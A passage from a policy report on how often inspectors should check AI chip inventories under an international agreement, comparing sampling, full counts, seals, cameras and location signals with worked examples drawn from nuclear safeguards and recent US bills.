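Part of the disagreement is about which chips to count. Epoch AI suggests that the American figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes an American official who described the figure as Huawei's production capacity for the year. The American figure could then exclude chips assembled from stockpiled foreign dies, while the others include them.

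Even for Nvidia, whose accounts are public, estimates can be off by more than 5%. Epoch AI used the company's revenue and prices to estimate how many chips of its two latest generations it had shipped outside China by October 2025. It estimated 4.3 million Hoppers (H100s and H200s) and 2.54 million Blackwells (the newer generation), while Nvidia's chief executive gave 4 million and 3 million. The errors almost cancel in the total number of chips, which is 2% too low, but they cancel less in total computing power, because a Blackwell is more than twice as fast as a Hopper. Based on the speeds in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), Epoch AI's figures put total computing power about 7% too low.

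Estimates of the chips already in a country are also uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's legal purchases from foreign companies at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 (14% below to 24% above the central figure). This excludes smuggled chips. In 2023 CNAS simulated a concerted smuggling effort and got results ranging from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Epoch AI's later estimate was somewhat higher than CNAS's or ChinaTalk's, though each central estimate fell within the others' ranges.

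An agency with spies and satellite images might do better than these analysts, but even an estimate within 5% would be too rough for a chip balance. If a country has a million H100-equivalents, 5% is 50,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about two months. The reply in the online discussion made a similar point about destroying chips. If a deal is meant to leave a country with 10% of its stock, but 5% was never counted, the country keeps about 15%.

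Estimating more often would not help much, because analysts know less about short periods than long ones. Epoch AI, for example, is more confident in its yearly totals for the high-bandwidth memory market than in its figures for any single quarter. Like a cut-off error, assigning a sale to the wrong quarter distorts two quarterly figures but may leave the yearly total unchanged.

### If inspectors count every chip exactly

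If inspectors identify and count every chip without error, closing the balance more often causes no false alarms, because MUF is zero whenever nothing is missing. Inspectors do not have to raise the alarm threshold as they add tests, since a MUF of even one chip proves that a chip is missing.

Splitting a diversion into small thefts does not help the diverter when the count is exact, because there are no measurement errors to hide the losses. If someone takes 1,200 chips evenly over a year, a monthly count will show 100 missing each time and a weekly count about 23.

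A list of serial numbers also lets inspectors keep looking for missing chips from one balance to the next, until someone explains where they are. In plutonium accounts, a loss that goes unnoticed in January normally drops out of the February balance. With a list, missed losses accumulate, so each later check has a better chance of finding them.

Closing the balance more often also takes more staff time. CNAS expected staff to need less than ten minutes to inspect a chip that its owner had sent in. At ten minutes per chip, one count of 100,000 chips would take about 16,700 hours, or a year of full-time work for nine people. Monthly counts would need about 110 people and weekly counts about 480. Reading the chips' identifiers automatically could reduce this work, if inspectors could trust the readings.

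### Checking a random sample each month

Sampling makes frequent checks much cheaper. If 1% of the declared chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

Detection probability = 1 − 0.99^n

If 1% of the chips are missing, a monthly check of 100 randomly chosen chips has a 63% chance of finding at least one missing. After three monthly checks, inspectors have sampled 300 chips, and the chance rises to 95%. A single yearly check of 1,200 chips is almost certain to find a missing one, with about a 6 in a million chance of failure. But if the chips disappeared the day after the previous check, inspectors would find out almost a year late.

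Twelve monthly checks of 100 chips each sample as many chips in total as the yearly check. The table shows how the chance of detection builds up when 1,000 of 100,000 chips go missing, either all at once just after a check or evenly over the year.

| Monthly checks completed | All taken at the start | Taken evenly over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 8% |
| 3 | 95% | 39% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 83% |
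| 12 | 99.999% | 99.9% |

Splitting the yearly sample into monthly checks does not change the chance of detecting the sudden diversion, because the chance of missing every stolen chip depends only on the total number sampled. The average wait until detection falls from 12 months to 1.6. For the slow diversion, monthly checks are very slightly less likely than the yearly check to find anything by the end of the year, because few chips are missing when the early samples are taken. Separate monthly tests of a plutonium balance reduce the chance of detection far more.

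Chips that are missing for innocent reasons complicate this a little. In the quarterly example, 370 of the 109,000 chips in the books were in transit or had been thrown away without a record. A random sample of 100 has a 29% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would have to trace about four such chips a year, whether they took the samples monthly or all at once. With full monthly counts, they might have to trace several hundred every month.

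Removing chips for inspection would add little to normal maintenance. CNAS calculated that its proposed inspections would remove one of every 2,000 chips each year, while about 100 of every 2,000 would fail anyway.

### When the sampling figures hold

The calculation assumes that the chips stay missing. If the diverter returns the 1,000 chips after 43 days, as in the earlier training-run example, one or two monthly checks fall within that time, and the chance of detection is 63% or 87% respectively. A yearly check on a random date has a 12% chance of falling within those 43 days, and a diverter who knows the date in advance can avoid the check entirely. Frequent sampling is therefore especially useful for detecting chips that are taken and later returned.

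The samples must also be random and independent. If a diverter takes whole servers, opening 13 eight-chip servers gives only 13 independent samples, not 104, and the chance of detection is 12% instead of 63%. Inspectors should pick 100 chips at random from the full list, which will nearly all be in different servers. They must also go wherever those chips are, since a diverter would take chips from any site they routinely skipped.

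The operator must not have time to bring a missing chip back before inspectors check for it. CNAS suggested that owners could post the selected chips to a government office, with a deadline short enough to show that the chips had not been in Russia or China. This works against smuggling across borders, but a government with a secret data centre an hour away could fetch any chip that inspectors asked for. Under an international agreement, inspectors would therefore have to choose the serial numbers after arriving at the site.

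Finally, inspections must prevent operators from moving chips between sites to have them counted twice. Suppose two data centres each declare 50,000 chips, and 1,000 are missing from the first. If inspectors visit the first on Monday and the second on Friday, the operator could use one or two lorries to bring 1,000 chips in 125 servers from the second site for the Monday visit and return them by Thursday. Inspectors could detect the borrowed chips by their genuine serial numbers, which are on the second site's list. If the operator can forge the labels, inspectors need another way to prevent double counting.

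The simplest solution is to check all the sites at the same time. Inspectors could also forbid transfers during the check, which would remove most of the cut-off error too, or watch each site's exits until they had checked every site. Baker lists this kind of continuous monitoring among the methods used in nuclear arms control.

When all sites are checked simultaneously, travel is the main expense. In a country with 30 sites, a monthly sample of 100 chips is three or four chips per site, which takes each team less than an hour to check. But the inspectorate needs 30 teams on the same day and makes 360 visits a year, compared with 30 visits for a yearly sample of 1,200 chips.

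## How often existing proposals and rules would check chips

Designers of chip agreements have written far more about what inspectors would check than about how often. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty, gives the clearest figure, requiring each country to update a register of its chips at least every 90 days. Other proposals use words such as "regularly", or rely on cameras and signals from the chips between counts. The main American bill on chip location had not become law by early December 2026, and its committee text mentions only "periodic" audits, as one option among several.

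### The 90-day register in the draft treaty

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each country would give the treaty's technical body a register of all its clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the location of each cluster, the type and number of chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist. The country would have to submit an updated version at least every 90 days. It would also have to announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval, and inspectors would be allowed to observe the move.

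The notes to this article cite earlier treaties under which countries declared warships and missiles, but they give no reason for the 90-day interval. That interval is long compared with some conversion times. In the earlier example, 1,000 chips were diverted for 43 days. If they were taken just after an update, they could be back in place more than six weeks before the next update is due.

The 90-day rule limits how out of date the register can be, but a shorter interval would not help much by itself, because the register is the country's own declaration. A government that is hiding a diversion can list the missing chips as present every day as easily as every 90 days. The draft therefore also requires continuous on-site verification at declared facilities to find any missing chips.

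Other rules in the draft treaty would remove some of the errors in a chip balance. Broken and surplus chips would stay on the register until the technical body certified their destruction, so staff could not simply throw them away. Inspectors would know from advance notice of transfers which chips to expect in transit when a balance is closed.

Inspectors have no agreed opening stock until the register arrives, which leaves a gap in the first 120 days. The drafters mention a staged alternative in which countries declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This order roughly follows how hard the sites are to find, with the easiest first. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation*, which contains notes to an earlier version of the draft, describes a site with 100,000 chips as easy to find, one with 10,000 as probably easy,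 one with 1,000 as uncertain, and one with fewer than 100 as possibly quite difficult. But states might use the extra time that staging allows to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

The two versions also differ over who does the checking. In the earlier one, the domestic government and a single international agency oversee each data centre. In the later one, the member countries do the monitoring and the technical body coordinates it, with the United States and China running parallel efforts. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, prefers a neutral body for an agreement with many members. Two countries can manage inspections of each other, but hundreds of these bilateral arrangements are hard to coordinate, and governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Parallel efforts also require more visits. If American and Chinese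 teams each visited 30 sites every month, they would make 720 visits a year, compared with 360 for a single team.

### Tracking new chips from the factory

For newly made chips, the draft requires continuous monitoring instead of periodic checks. Monitoring starts in the factories that make the processors and the high-bandwidth memory, and continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the chips are installed in a declared cluster. Any factory where monitoring is not feasible must stop making AI chips. The aim is to prevent unmonitored supply chains from forming. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

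Monitoring production looks feasible because so few factories make the parts. According to notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC accounts for around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the memory supply. The later version of the draft also mentions China's own emerging supply chain.

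Baker suggests several ways to monitor a factory. Instruments on the chip-making machines could record output, and inspectors could look for undeclared purchases of materials and check what leaves the factory.

### Baker's random inspections

Baker's study of nuclear arms control has an annex on verifying chip accounts, offered as an illustration of what might work, not as a policy proposal. Under his hypothetical agreement, countries "regularly" report the locations, specifications and identifiers of their AI chips to an international organisation. Inspectors choose identifiers at random, and the operator must show them those chips. Baker does not specify an interval between inspections, but he wants many of them to be randomly timed and at short notice, for efficiency and to prevent cover-ups. He also suggests that sites keep chips for a minimum period after delivery, so that an operator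 cannot always claim that the selected chips have just left.

A second annex, on costs, implies one round of sampling a year. Baker calculates that inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, out of a deliberately high total of 2.5 billion, for a 90% chance of detecting a violation. His formula gives these figures only if inspectors sample once a year, which fits his assumption that a violation requires 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a whole year. If the forbidden result took only a month, inspectors would need about twelve rounds a year and would have to examine 690,000 to 6.9 million chips.

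Monthly rounds might still be affordable. By Baker's rough estimate, interruptions to data centres from one round a year would cost 0.006% of world output, about three times the cost of interruptions from IAEA inspections. Twelve rounds would cost about 0.08%, roughly 35 times the IAEA figure. But he makes the extreme assumption that AI chips account for all of world output. If they accounted for a tenth of it, monthly rounds would cost about three and a half times the IAEA figure.

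The number of visits also looks manageable. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres worldwide. An inspectorate of the same size could visit each one 3 to 29 times a year. The estimates are several years old, but they include many data centres without advanced AI chips.

Nuclear inspections have sometimes been much more frequent than monthly. According to Baker, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed daily inspections at some types of facility. In countries with an additional protocol, inspectors can get access within two hours for some inspections that previously required 24 hours' notice.

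### Where later reports turn to continuous monitoring

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners and data-centre operators register their chips with a central regulator. Each sale would require an update with the new owner and location, and international inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips was present. The chapter on locating chips sets no interval for these visits, but it recommends cameras and perimeter controls if routine inspections would be too infrequent to detect chips that someone moves and uses.

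Baker and colleagues also list cameras, chip custody records and inspections for undeclared clusters as options, but their summary gives no inspection interval. They focus on confirming what declared chips have computed and treat cameras as a supplement to stronger methods.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examine which kinds of agreement countries could verify. They conclude that countries cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but might be able to within a few years if they install special monitoring hardware and build a data centre that all sides trust. None of their three main findings concerns the interval between checks, but one of their assumptions is relevant to it. They assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency. Inspectors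 would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones, which would make every closing more expensive.

| Proposal | What is checked | By whom | How often | Reason given for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, installed chips | Chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and their use | Member countries, coordinated by a technical body | Register updated at least every 90 days; continuous checks on site | None in the article's notes for the 90 days |
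| Draft treaty, new chips | Production, sale, transfer and installation | Monitoring coordinated by the technical body | Continuously until installation | To prevent unmonitored supply chains |
| Baker | Location, identity and integrity of chips | International inspectors | Random dates at short notice; one sampling round a year in the cost estimate | Efficiency and preventing cover-ups |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Registered chips, by random sample | International inspectors | Register updated at each sale; no interval for inspections | Continuous monitoring if visits are too infrequent |
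| Baker and colleagues | Large-scale use of AI chips, and undeclared clusters | States, using devices, staff interviews and intelligence | None in the summary | None in the summary |
| Harack and colleagues | Compliance with several kinds of AI agreement | States or an international institution | None in the main findings | None in the main findings |

### Counts, continuous watch and location signals

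A physical count can cover every chip on the register, including chips that are switched off, in storage or broken. It also needs no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates both a chip register and physical inspections as highly feasible within a year. The main weakness is that someone could take chips after one visit and return them before the next.

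Seals and cameras can cover the time between counts. An intact seal indicates that nobody has opened a container since the last inspection, so inspectors do not have to count its contents again. A camera can record a removal as it happens. The draft treaty cites the IAEA's use of more than 23,000 seals, over 1,400 cameras, and 400 radiation and other sensors. It also cites the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned a class of missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors at designated former missile factories could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

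Continuous recording gives early warning only if someone looks at the recordings soon enough. If inspectors collected them once a quarter, they might learn of a removal three months late. Seals also work less well on servers in use than on chips in storage. If 9% of chips failed each year, as in the Llama 3 training run, and each repair meant opening a sealed server, inspectors would have to replace about 25 seals a day for every 100,000 chips.

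The greatest obstacle to continuous monitoring is probably that governments and companies may not want a rival's cameras or inspectors inside their data centres. The draft would let sensitive sites use more automated methods and admit foreign inspectors less often, though its notes warn that countries might see this unequal treatment as unfair. Cameras also cover only the places where they are installed, and they cannot correct a mistake in the first count.

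Location signals allow frequent checks without visits. In the usual design, servers at known locations send messages to a chip, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key when it replies. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 300 km from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The chip could do this every hour while revealing only its general location, which a government may find easier to accept than foreign cameras.

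That precision may be enough to show that an exported chip has not gone to a distant country, but it cannot show that the chip is still in its declared building. Location signals are therefore better suited to export controls than to an agreement in which the government itself might move chips to a secret site an hour away.

The method also depends on the chip keeping its key secret, since anyone who extracted the key could make other hardware answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers existing chips likely to be insecure against the most capable states, and estimates that location tracking by such signals would take two to four years. Replacing most existing chips with new, more secure ones would take more than a year. It might be faster to put existing chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a separate secure processor, which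 could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit.

The same technology could limit the damage from a diversion that nobody notices. A regulator could license each chip for a fixed period and renew the licence only if the operator met certain conditions. With 30-day licences, a diverted chip would stop working within 30 days if its security held.

### Why a location signal does not close a balance

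Of the four figures in a balance, a location signal helps only with the stock found, and only for chips that can answer.

Suppose a country has registered 100,000 chips and 96,000 respond from roughly the right places. The other 4,000 may be switched off, in storage, under repair, in transit, too old to send a signal, or stolen. Hourly signals would give inspectors 8,760 sets of responses a year, but they could not close the balance even once without accounting for the 4,000 silent chips by other means.

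The signals would still save work, because inspectors who trusted them would have to look for 4,000 chips instead of 100,000 and would know which serial numbers had just gone silent. Requiring inspectors to look for any chip that stays silent for more than a few days would also limit how long a diverter could pass off a missing chip as switched off. Inspectors would still need to visit a random sample of the chips that answer, to confirm that the signals are genuine.

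Chips that a factory never registers are a harder problem. Like an undeclared opening stock, they appear in neither the books nor the count, and signals from registered chips do not reveal them. Inspectors can find them only by monitoring the factory or searching for undeclared sites.

### American bills and reporting duties

American lawmakers have focused on the smuggling of exported chips to China. Their main bill on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland, 2026) reports that congressional leaders later agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of early December it had not yet passed this one.

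The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements, and location signals as three possible methods. These methods provide very different evidence. For example, an inspector can check a company's list against the chips instead of relying on the company to report accurately.

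*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's March text, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one option. The Commerce Department would choose which option to require. The quoted passage does not define "periodic", so an audit every three years could presumably qualify. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, but that deadline does not set how often checks would happen.

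Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice. Operators who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The Commerce Department could still fix this in its rules, because "periodic" visits don't have to be evenly spaced or announced.

Chip makers and lawmakers have disagreed about whether location tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Newsroom America reported that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

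Eastland reports that Nvidia then announced its own requirement that customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. The announcement suggests that tracking is practical when customers cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence that the software would work against a government intent on deception. The requirement also does not cover every owner of Nvidia chips.

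The act would also require chip makers to report credible information about possible diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This duty begins when someone learns of a problem, so a manufacturer may have nothing to report if nobody checks the chips. A regular inventory would produce a result even when nobody suspected a loss.

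Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require licences to export or re-export certain chips or transfer them within a foreign country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Licence records could help inspectors reconstruct receipts and shipments, but a licence does not show that the approved owner still has the chip six months later.

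Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would set deadlines for responding to tips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. The bill would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected in successful cases. A formal investigation would have to begin within 60 days of a credible report, and whistleblowers would receive updates every 30 days while it continued. Someone who used 1,000 diverted chips for a 43-day project could finish before the investigation had to begin, even if a whistleblower reported the diversion on the first day.

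## Working out a closing schedule for a chip agreement

A slow start to an investigation is only one of the delays between a diversion and a response. If someone takes chips just after a closing, the parties have to wait for the next closing, for the reports, for inspectors to establish what happened, and for governments to act. They can stop the violation only if

Balance period + reporting + investigation + response ≤ conversion time

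Suppose reporting takes 3 days, investigation 10 and response 14, or 27 days in total. The table shows how much time that leaves for the balance period if someone takes 10,000 chips. Training needs two weeks of set-up, while copies of an existing model can run as soon as the first servers are ready.

| Forbidden result | Conversion time | Longest balance period |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^26 operations | 300 days | 273 days |
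| Training run of 10^25 operations | 43 days | 16 days |
| Training run of 10^24 operations | 17 days | None |
| Running copies of an existing model | 3 days | None |

In the last two cases, the response would come too late even if inspectors counted the chips continuously. The parties would have to shorten the other delays or stop chips from leaving.

### How long investigations take

Ten days for an investigation may be optimistic. The case with the clearest dates is the 2005 leak at THORP, the British reprocessing plant. The leak was accidental, but it affected the accounts as a theft would have. A pipe in a sealed cell probably began to crack in July 2004 and got much worse on 15 January 2005. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the first clear sign in the accounts came on 17 March, 47 days after the relevant reprocessing campaign ended. The discrepancy was 3%, when anything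 within 0.45% was normal.

An independent check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed it to a mistake in a complex calculation and kept the plant running. In mid-April the final results for two other campaigns showed discrepancies of 3.9% and 9%. A camera inspection was requested on 15 April but started late because operations managers did not know the reason for it. The camera revealed the leaked solution on 20 April, 34 days after the first clear sign. According to Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, the solution contained 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities.

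The campaign had lasted 142 days, so a shorter balance period could have produced the warning much earlier. It would not have shortened the 34 days, because staff already had the result and did not believe it. Other warnings had failed too. In August 2004 a laboratory found 50 grams of uranium per litre in liquid from the cell floor, but a computer link was down and the result never reached the people who could have acted on it. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the cell's level gauge gave more than 100 spurious alarms in nine months and that operators investigated two of them.

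Other discrepancies took years to explain. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples of highly radioactive liquid waste at Tokai. The results, which the Japanese authorities received in 1998, did not match the operator's declarations. In January 2003 the government said the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected. About two months later it cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

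At Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, plutonium built up inside the equipment until the accounting discrepancy reached about 70 kg. WISE, an anti-nuclear news service, reports that officials had known of the problem since 1988. Lyman (1998), in *Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility*, describes a $100 million effort over several years to reduce the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. Even then, the plant had an estimated 100–150 kg of plutonium in scrap that was hard to measure accurately.

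There is less evidence on chips. CNAS says that uncovering smuggling can take years, partly because the responsible American agency has too few staff and struggles to use existing trade data. Those years include the time before anyone suspects a particular shipment, so they probably overstate how long inspectors would need once they knew which serial numbers were missing. The inspectors would be looking for specific objects, whereas the staff at THORP and Tokai first had to decide whether their measurements were right.

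### Putting deadlines on an investigation

The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Formula Quantities of Strategic Special Nuclear Material* (1987) requires factories that handle weapon-usable uranium or plutonium to use tests with a 95% chance of detecting the sudden loss of 5 kg of uranium-235 or 2 kg of plutonium. The operator has to detect the loss within three working days for the most sensitive material and seven calendar days for the rest. The rules do not apply to reprocessing plants, where such losses would be much harder to detect.

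If the estimated loss exceeds the limit, the operator must suspend the processing concerned until the investigation is complete, though a continuous process may run for another 24 hours while staff look for mistakes in the records. Each operator has approved time limits for resolving alarms and must telephone the regulator if it misses one. The operator may blame a clerical or computational error only if that error "clearly was the cause". The THORP staff's belief that there must be a mistake somewhere would not have met this standard.

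These requirements do not show how quickly operators resolve real alarms. But according to guidance from the regulator, the NRC (1995), detecting a loss promptly and narrowing down its location both make an alarm easier to resolve. A shorter balance period can therefore shorten the investigation, since staff have two weeks of transfers to check instead of a year's.

For AI agreements, Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps. Inspectors first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. They then concentrate samples and analysts on the suspicious site, and after that may use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an emergency, they could demand that some or all of the country's AI clusters be switched off. The ten days in the example might be divided into two for the operator to check its records, three for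 inspectors to search for the chips, and five for both sides to investigate more widely.

Switching off declared clusters would stop misuse of the chips there, but not of chips already moved to a secret site. For those, the 14 days allowed for a response have to cover both finding the site and diplomacy, which together may take much longer. Baker notes that the United States did not accuse Russia of violating the INF Treaty until about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile, perhaps because the violation was impossible to recognise until late in testing.

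### A worked example

In this example, whose figures are invented, a country has one million chips. The cut-off error at each closing has a standard deviation of 2,000 chips, and random errors in recording receipts, shipments and scrapping have a standard deviation of 3,000 chips over a year. There are no systematic errors. Inspectors compare only the totals and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year.

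With n balances a year, each has the standard deviation

σ = √(2 × 2,000² + 3,000²/n)

The standard deviation of the balance, σ, is 4,123 chips for a yearly balance, 2,958 for a monthly one and 2,859 for a weekly one. A sudden loss has a 95% chance of detection if it equals (z + 1.645)σ, where z is the threshold multiplier that keeps the yearly false-alarm probability at 5%. For monthly balances z is 2.63, so the loss is 4.275 × 2,958, or about 12,600 chips.

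| Schedule | Sudden loss detected with 95% probability | Chance of detecting 13,600 chips taken evenly over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 13,600 | 95% |
| Monthly | 12,600 | 14% |
| Every two weeks | 13,100 | 9% |
| Weekly | 13,500 | 7% |
| Monthly, plus a test of the yearly total | 13,300 | At least 91% |
| Every two weeks, plus a test of the yearly total | 13,700 | At least 91% |

The chances for separate tests are approximate, because the calculation treats successive balances as independent although each shares an inventory with the next.

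Closing more often barely changes the size of the sudden loss that inspectors can detect, because the cut-off errors remain and the detection threshold rises with the number of tests. But with closings every two weeks, inspectors would detect a sudden loss within 14 days instead of up to a year later.

Separate tests are very bad at detecting slow losses. Even two closings a year would reduce the chance of detecting the slow loss to 74%, so if inspectors followed Avenhaus and Frick and required at least a 75% chance of detection, they could close only once a year.

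The combined schedules avoid this by giving half of the false-alarm allowance to the interim tests and half to a test of the yearly total, as in the nuclear examples. Adding the yearly test to monthly closings slightly raises the smallest sudden loss that inspectors can detect, from 12,600 to 13,300 chips, but it lets them detect the slow loss with 91% probability.

Detection at the end of the year may still be too late. If the diverter starts using each chip immediately, the stolen chips will have performed 10^25 operations after about four months and 8.6 × 10^25 by the end of the year. The yearly test would expose the violation and might deter it, but it could not stop a run of 10^25 operations. Inspectors need to check individual chips as well as totals to stop such a run.

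### If the errors, the quantity or the deadline change

The best schedule depends on which error is larger. The next table gives the sudden loss that separate tests detect with 95% probability.

| Cut-off error at each closing | Flow error in a year | Yearly | Monthly | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 13,600 | 12,600 | 13,500 |
| 200 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 3,900 | 2,400 |
| 2,000 | 300 | 9,400 | 12,100 | 13,400 |
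| 200 | 300 | 1,360 | 1,260 | 1,350 |

If inspectors reduce the cut-off error to 200 chips, for example by halting transfers during the count, weekly closing can detect a sudden loss a quarter the size of what yearly closing can detect. The smaller error also makes slow losses easier to detect. If 13,600 chips were taken evenly over the year, separate monthly tests would have a 65% chance of detecting the loss, up from 14%. If inspectors improve only the shipping records, closing more often makes even sudden losses harder to detect. An agreement should therefore reduce cut-off errors before it shortens the balance period.

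A smaller significant quantity is harder to detect. Suppose the parties want to detect the sudden loss of 1,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 operations in 43 days, including set-up. With the original errors, monthly tests have about a 6% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% false-alarm probability. To raise that chance to 95%, the parties would have to reduce the cut-off error to about 160 chips and the yearly flow error to about 240.

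Checking serial numbers at random is easier. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, inspectors must sample 299 chips if 10,000 of the million are missing, and 2,995 if 1,000 are missing. They have to trace any sampled chip that is in transit or under repair, but they do not need accurate totals.

With a three-day conversion time, daily closing would leave two days for everything else. It would also weaken the tests of the totals. A sudden loss would have to reach almost 15,000 chips for a 95% chance of detection, and the slow loss of 13,600 chips would raise an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than if nothing were missing. These figures are somewhat pessimistic because many of the same chips are in transit on consecutive days, so part of the cut-off error would cancel. But better statistics would still leave only two days. Baker and colleagues point out that speed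 of detection would not matter if the chips or their enclosures could physically prevent a violation, but nobody has yet shown that such devices would withstand a determined state.

### Different intervals for different holdings

Closing every chip balance at the same interval would waste effort, because some holdings are much easier to divert than others. American nuclear rules vary the interval for this reason. For the most sensitive items, operators must have a 99% chance of detecting a loss within 30 days if the items are in a vault, but within three working days if they are elsewhere in the protected area.

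The intervals below are also illustrative. They assume a significant quantity of 10,000 chips, a 43-day conversion time and 27 days for reporting, investigation and response.

| Holding | Main check | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Balance of working and rejected parts | Weekly, with continuous monitoring of exits |
| Chips in transit | Match between shipment and receipt | Every shipment, within seven days |
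| Large data centres | Random sample of serial numbers | Every two weeks, with a full count each year |
| Scattered small sites | Visits to randomly chosen sites | Monthly |
| Retired chips | Seals in storage and witnessed destruction | Every two weeks until destruction |

A factory needs the shortest balance period because its output is new and everyone else's records start from the factory's. The most obvious way to hide production is to report working dies as rejects. If a factory makes 100,000 dies a month and 75% of them work, an operator who reports 70% gains 5,000 unrecorded dies a month and has a significant quantity after two months. Since the share of working dies varies naturally, inspectors would face a measurement problem much like the one in a plutonium plant. They could avoid most of this problem by testing a random sample of rejects before destruction.

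Chips in transit do not need a periodic balance if each shipment has its own deadline. If the buyer has not confirmed receipt after seven days, inspectors would treat the chips as missing and investigate. Adding these seven days to the other 27 gives 34, which is nine days under the limit. Baker suggests putting cameras and satellite positioning devices on the vehicles, and inspecting shipments at the destination to detect chips that went missing on the way.

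In large data centres, a sample of 299 chips every two weeks would have a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 10,000 from a stock of one million. If the country has 30 sites, inspectors would check about ten chips per site each time and make 780 visits a year. The yearly count detects slow losses and corrects the register. Inspectors should vary the dates of their visits but leave no more than 16 days between visits to the same site.

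Small sites are harder for inspectors to visit, but a diverter would take longer to empty them. If each site has 16 chips, a diverter must empty 625 of them to collect 10,000. If this takes two weeks longer than removing the chips from one data centre, the longest balance period rises from 16 days to 30. If the country has 5,000 such sites, inspectors who visit 23 at random each month, or 276 a year, have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 625 empty ones. CNAS would exempt small purchases, such as eight chips or fewer, as long as they remain a small part of the market. Without that condition, a diverter could split a large order into exempt ones.

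Retired chips may still work, so they should stay on the books until inspectors have seen them destroyed. If the owner disables them first and a diverter would need two months to repair them, inspectors could check the seals every 76 days instead of every 16. Baker also suggests a compulsory storage period long enough for the chips to become obsolete before disposal. But storage gives someone more time to steal them, and a large number of old chips can still do useful work. Prompt destruction would be safer wherever inspectors can attend.

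### The price of closing more often

Baker and colleagues expect that checks made several times faster will cost roughly that many times more, which is probably right for full inventories. According to Baker, a physical inventory at a large nuclear plant can take up to 10 inspectors 7–14 days. If the plant closed its balance every two weeks, a team that needs 14 days for each inventory would have to work there continuously.

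Random sampling is cheaper to speed up because most of its cost is fixed. CNAS designed a programme to check exported chips by post, with a new sample every two weeks. Together, the samples would give a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 smuggled chips within six months. CNAS puts the yearly cost at $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, because staff and offices account for nearly all of it. By the same figures, 299 inspections every two weeks would cost about $12.4 million a year, while 2,995 would cost at least $26 million and exceed the programme's planned capacity. Sending inspectors to sites in a rival country would cost more, so the slow rise in cost is more informative than the totals.

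Past a certain point, money is better spent on investigators than on more frequent closings. Moving from weekly to daily closing saves at most six days. Cutting the investigation from ten days to four also saves six days, without adding six closings a week. Baker and colleagues similarly say that speeding up detection by a few hours is of little value if clarification and political discussions take days.

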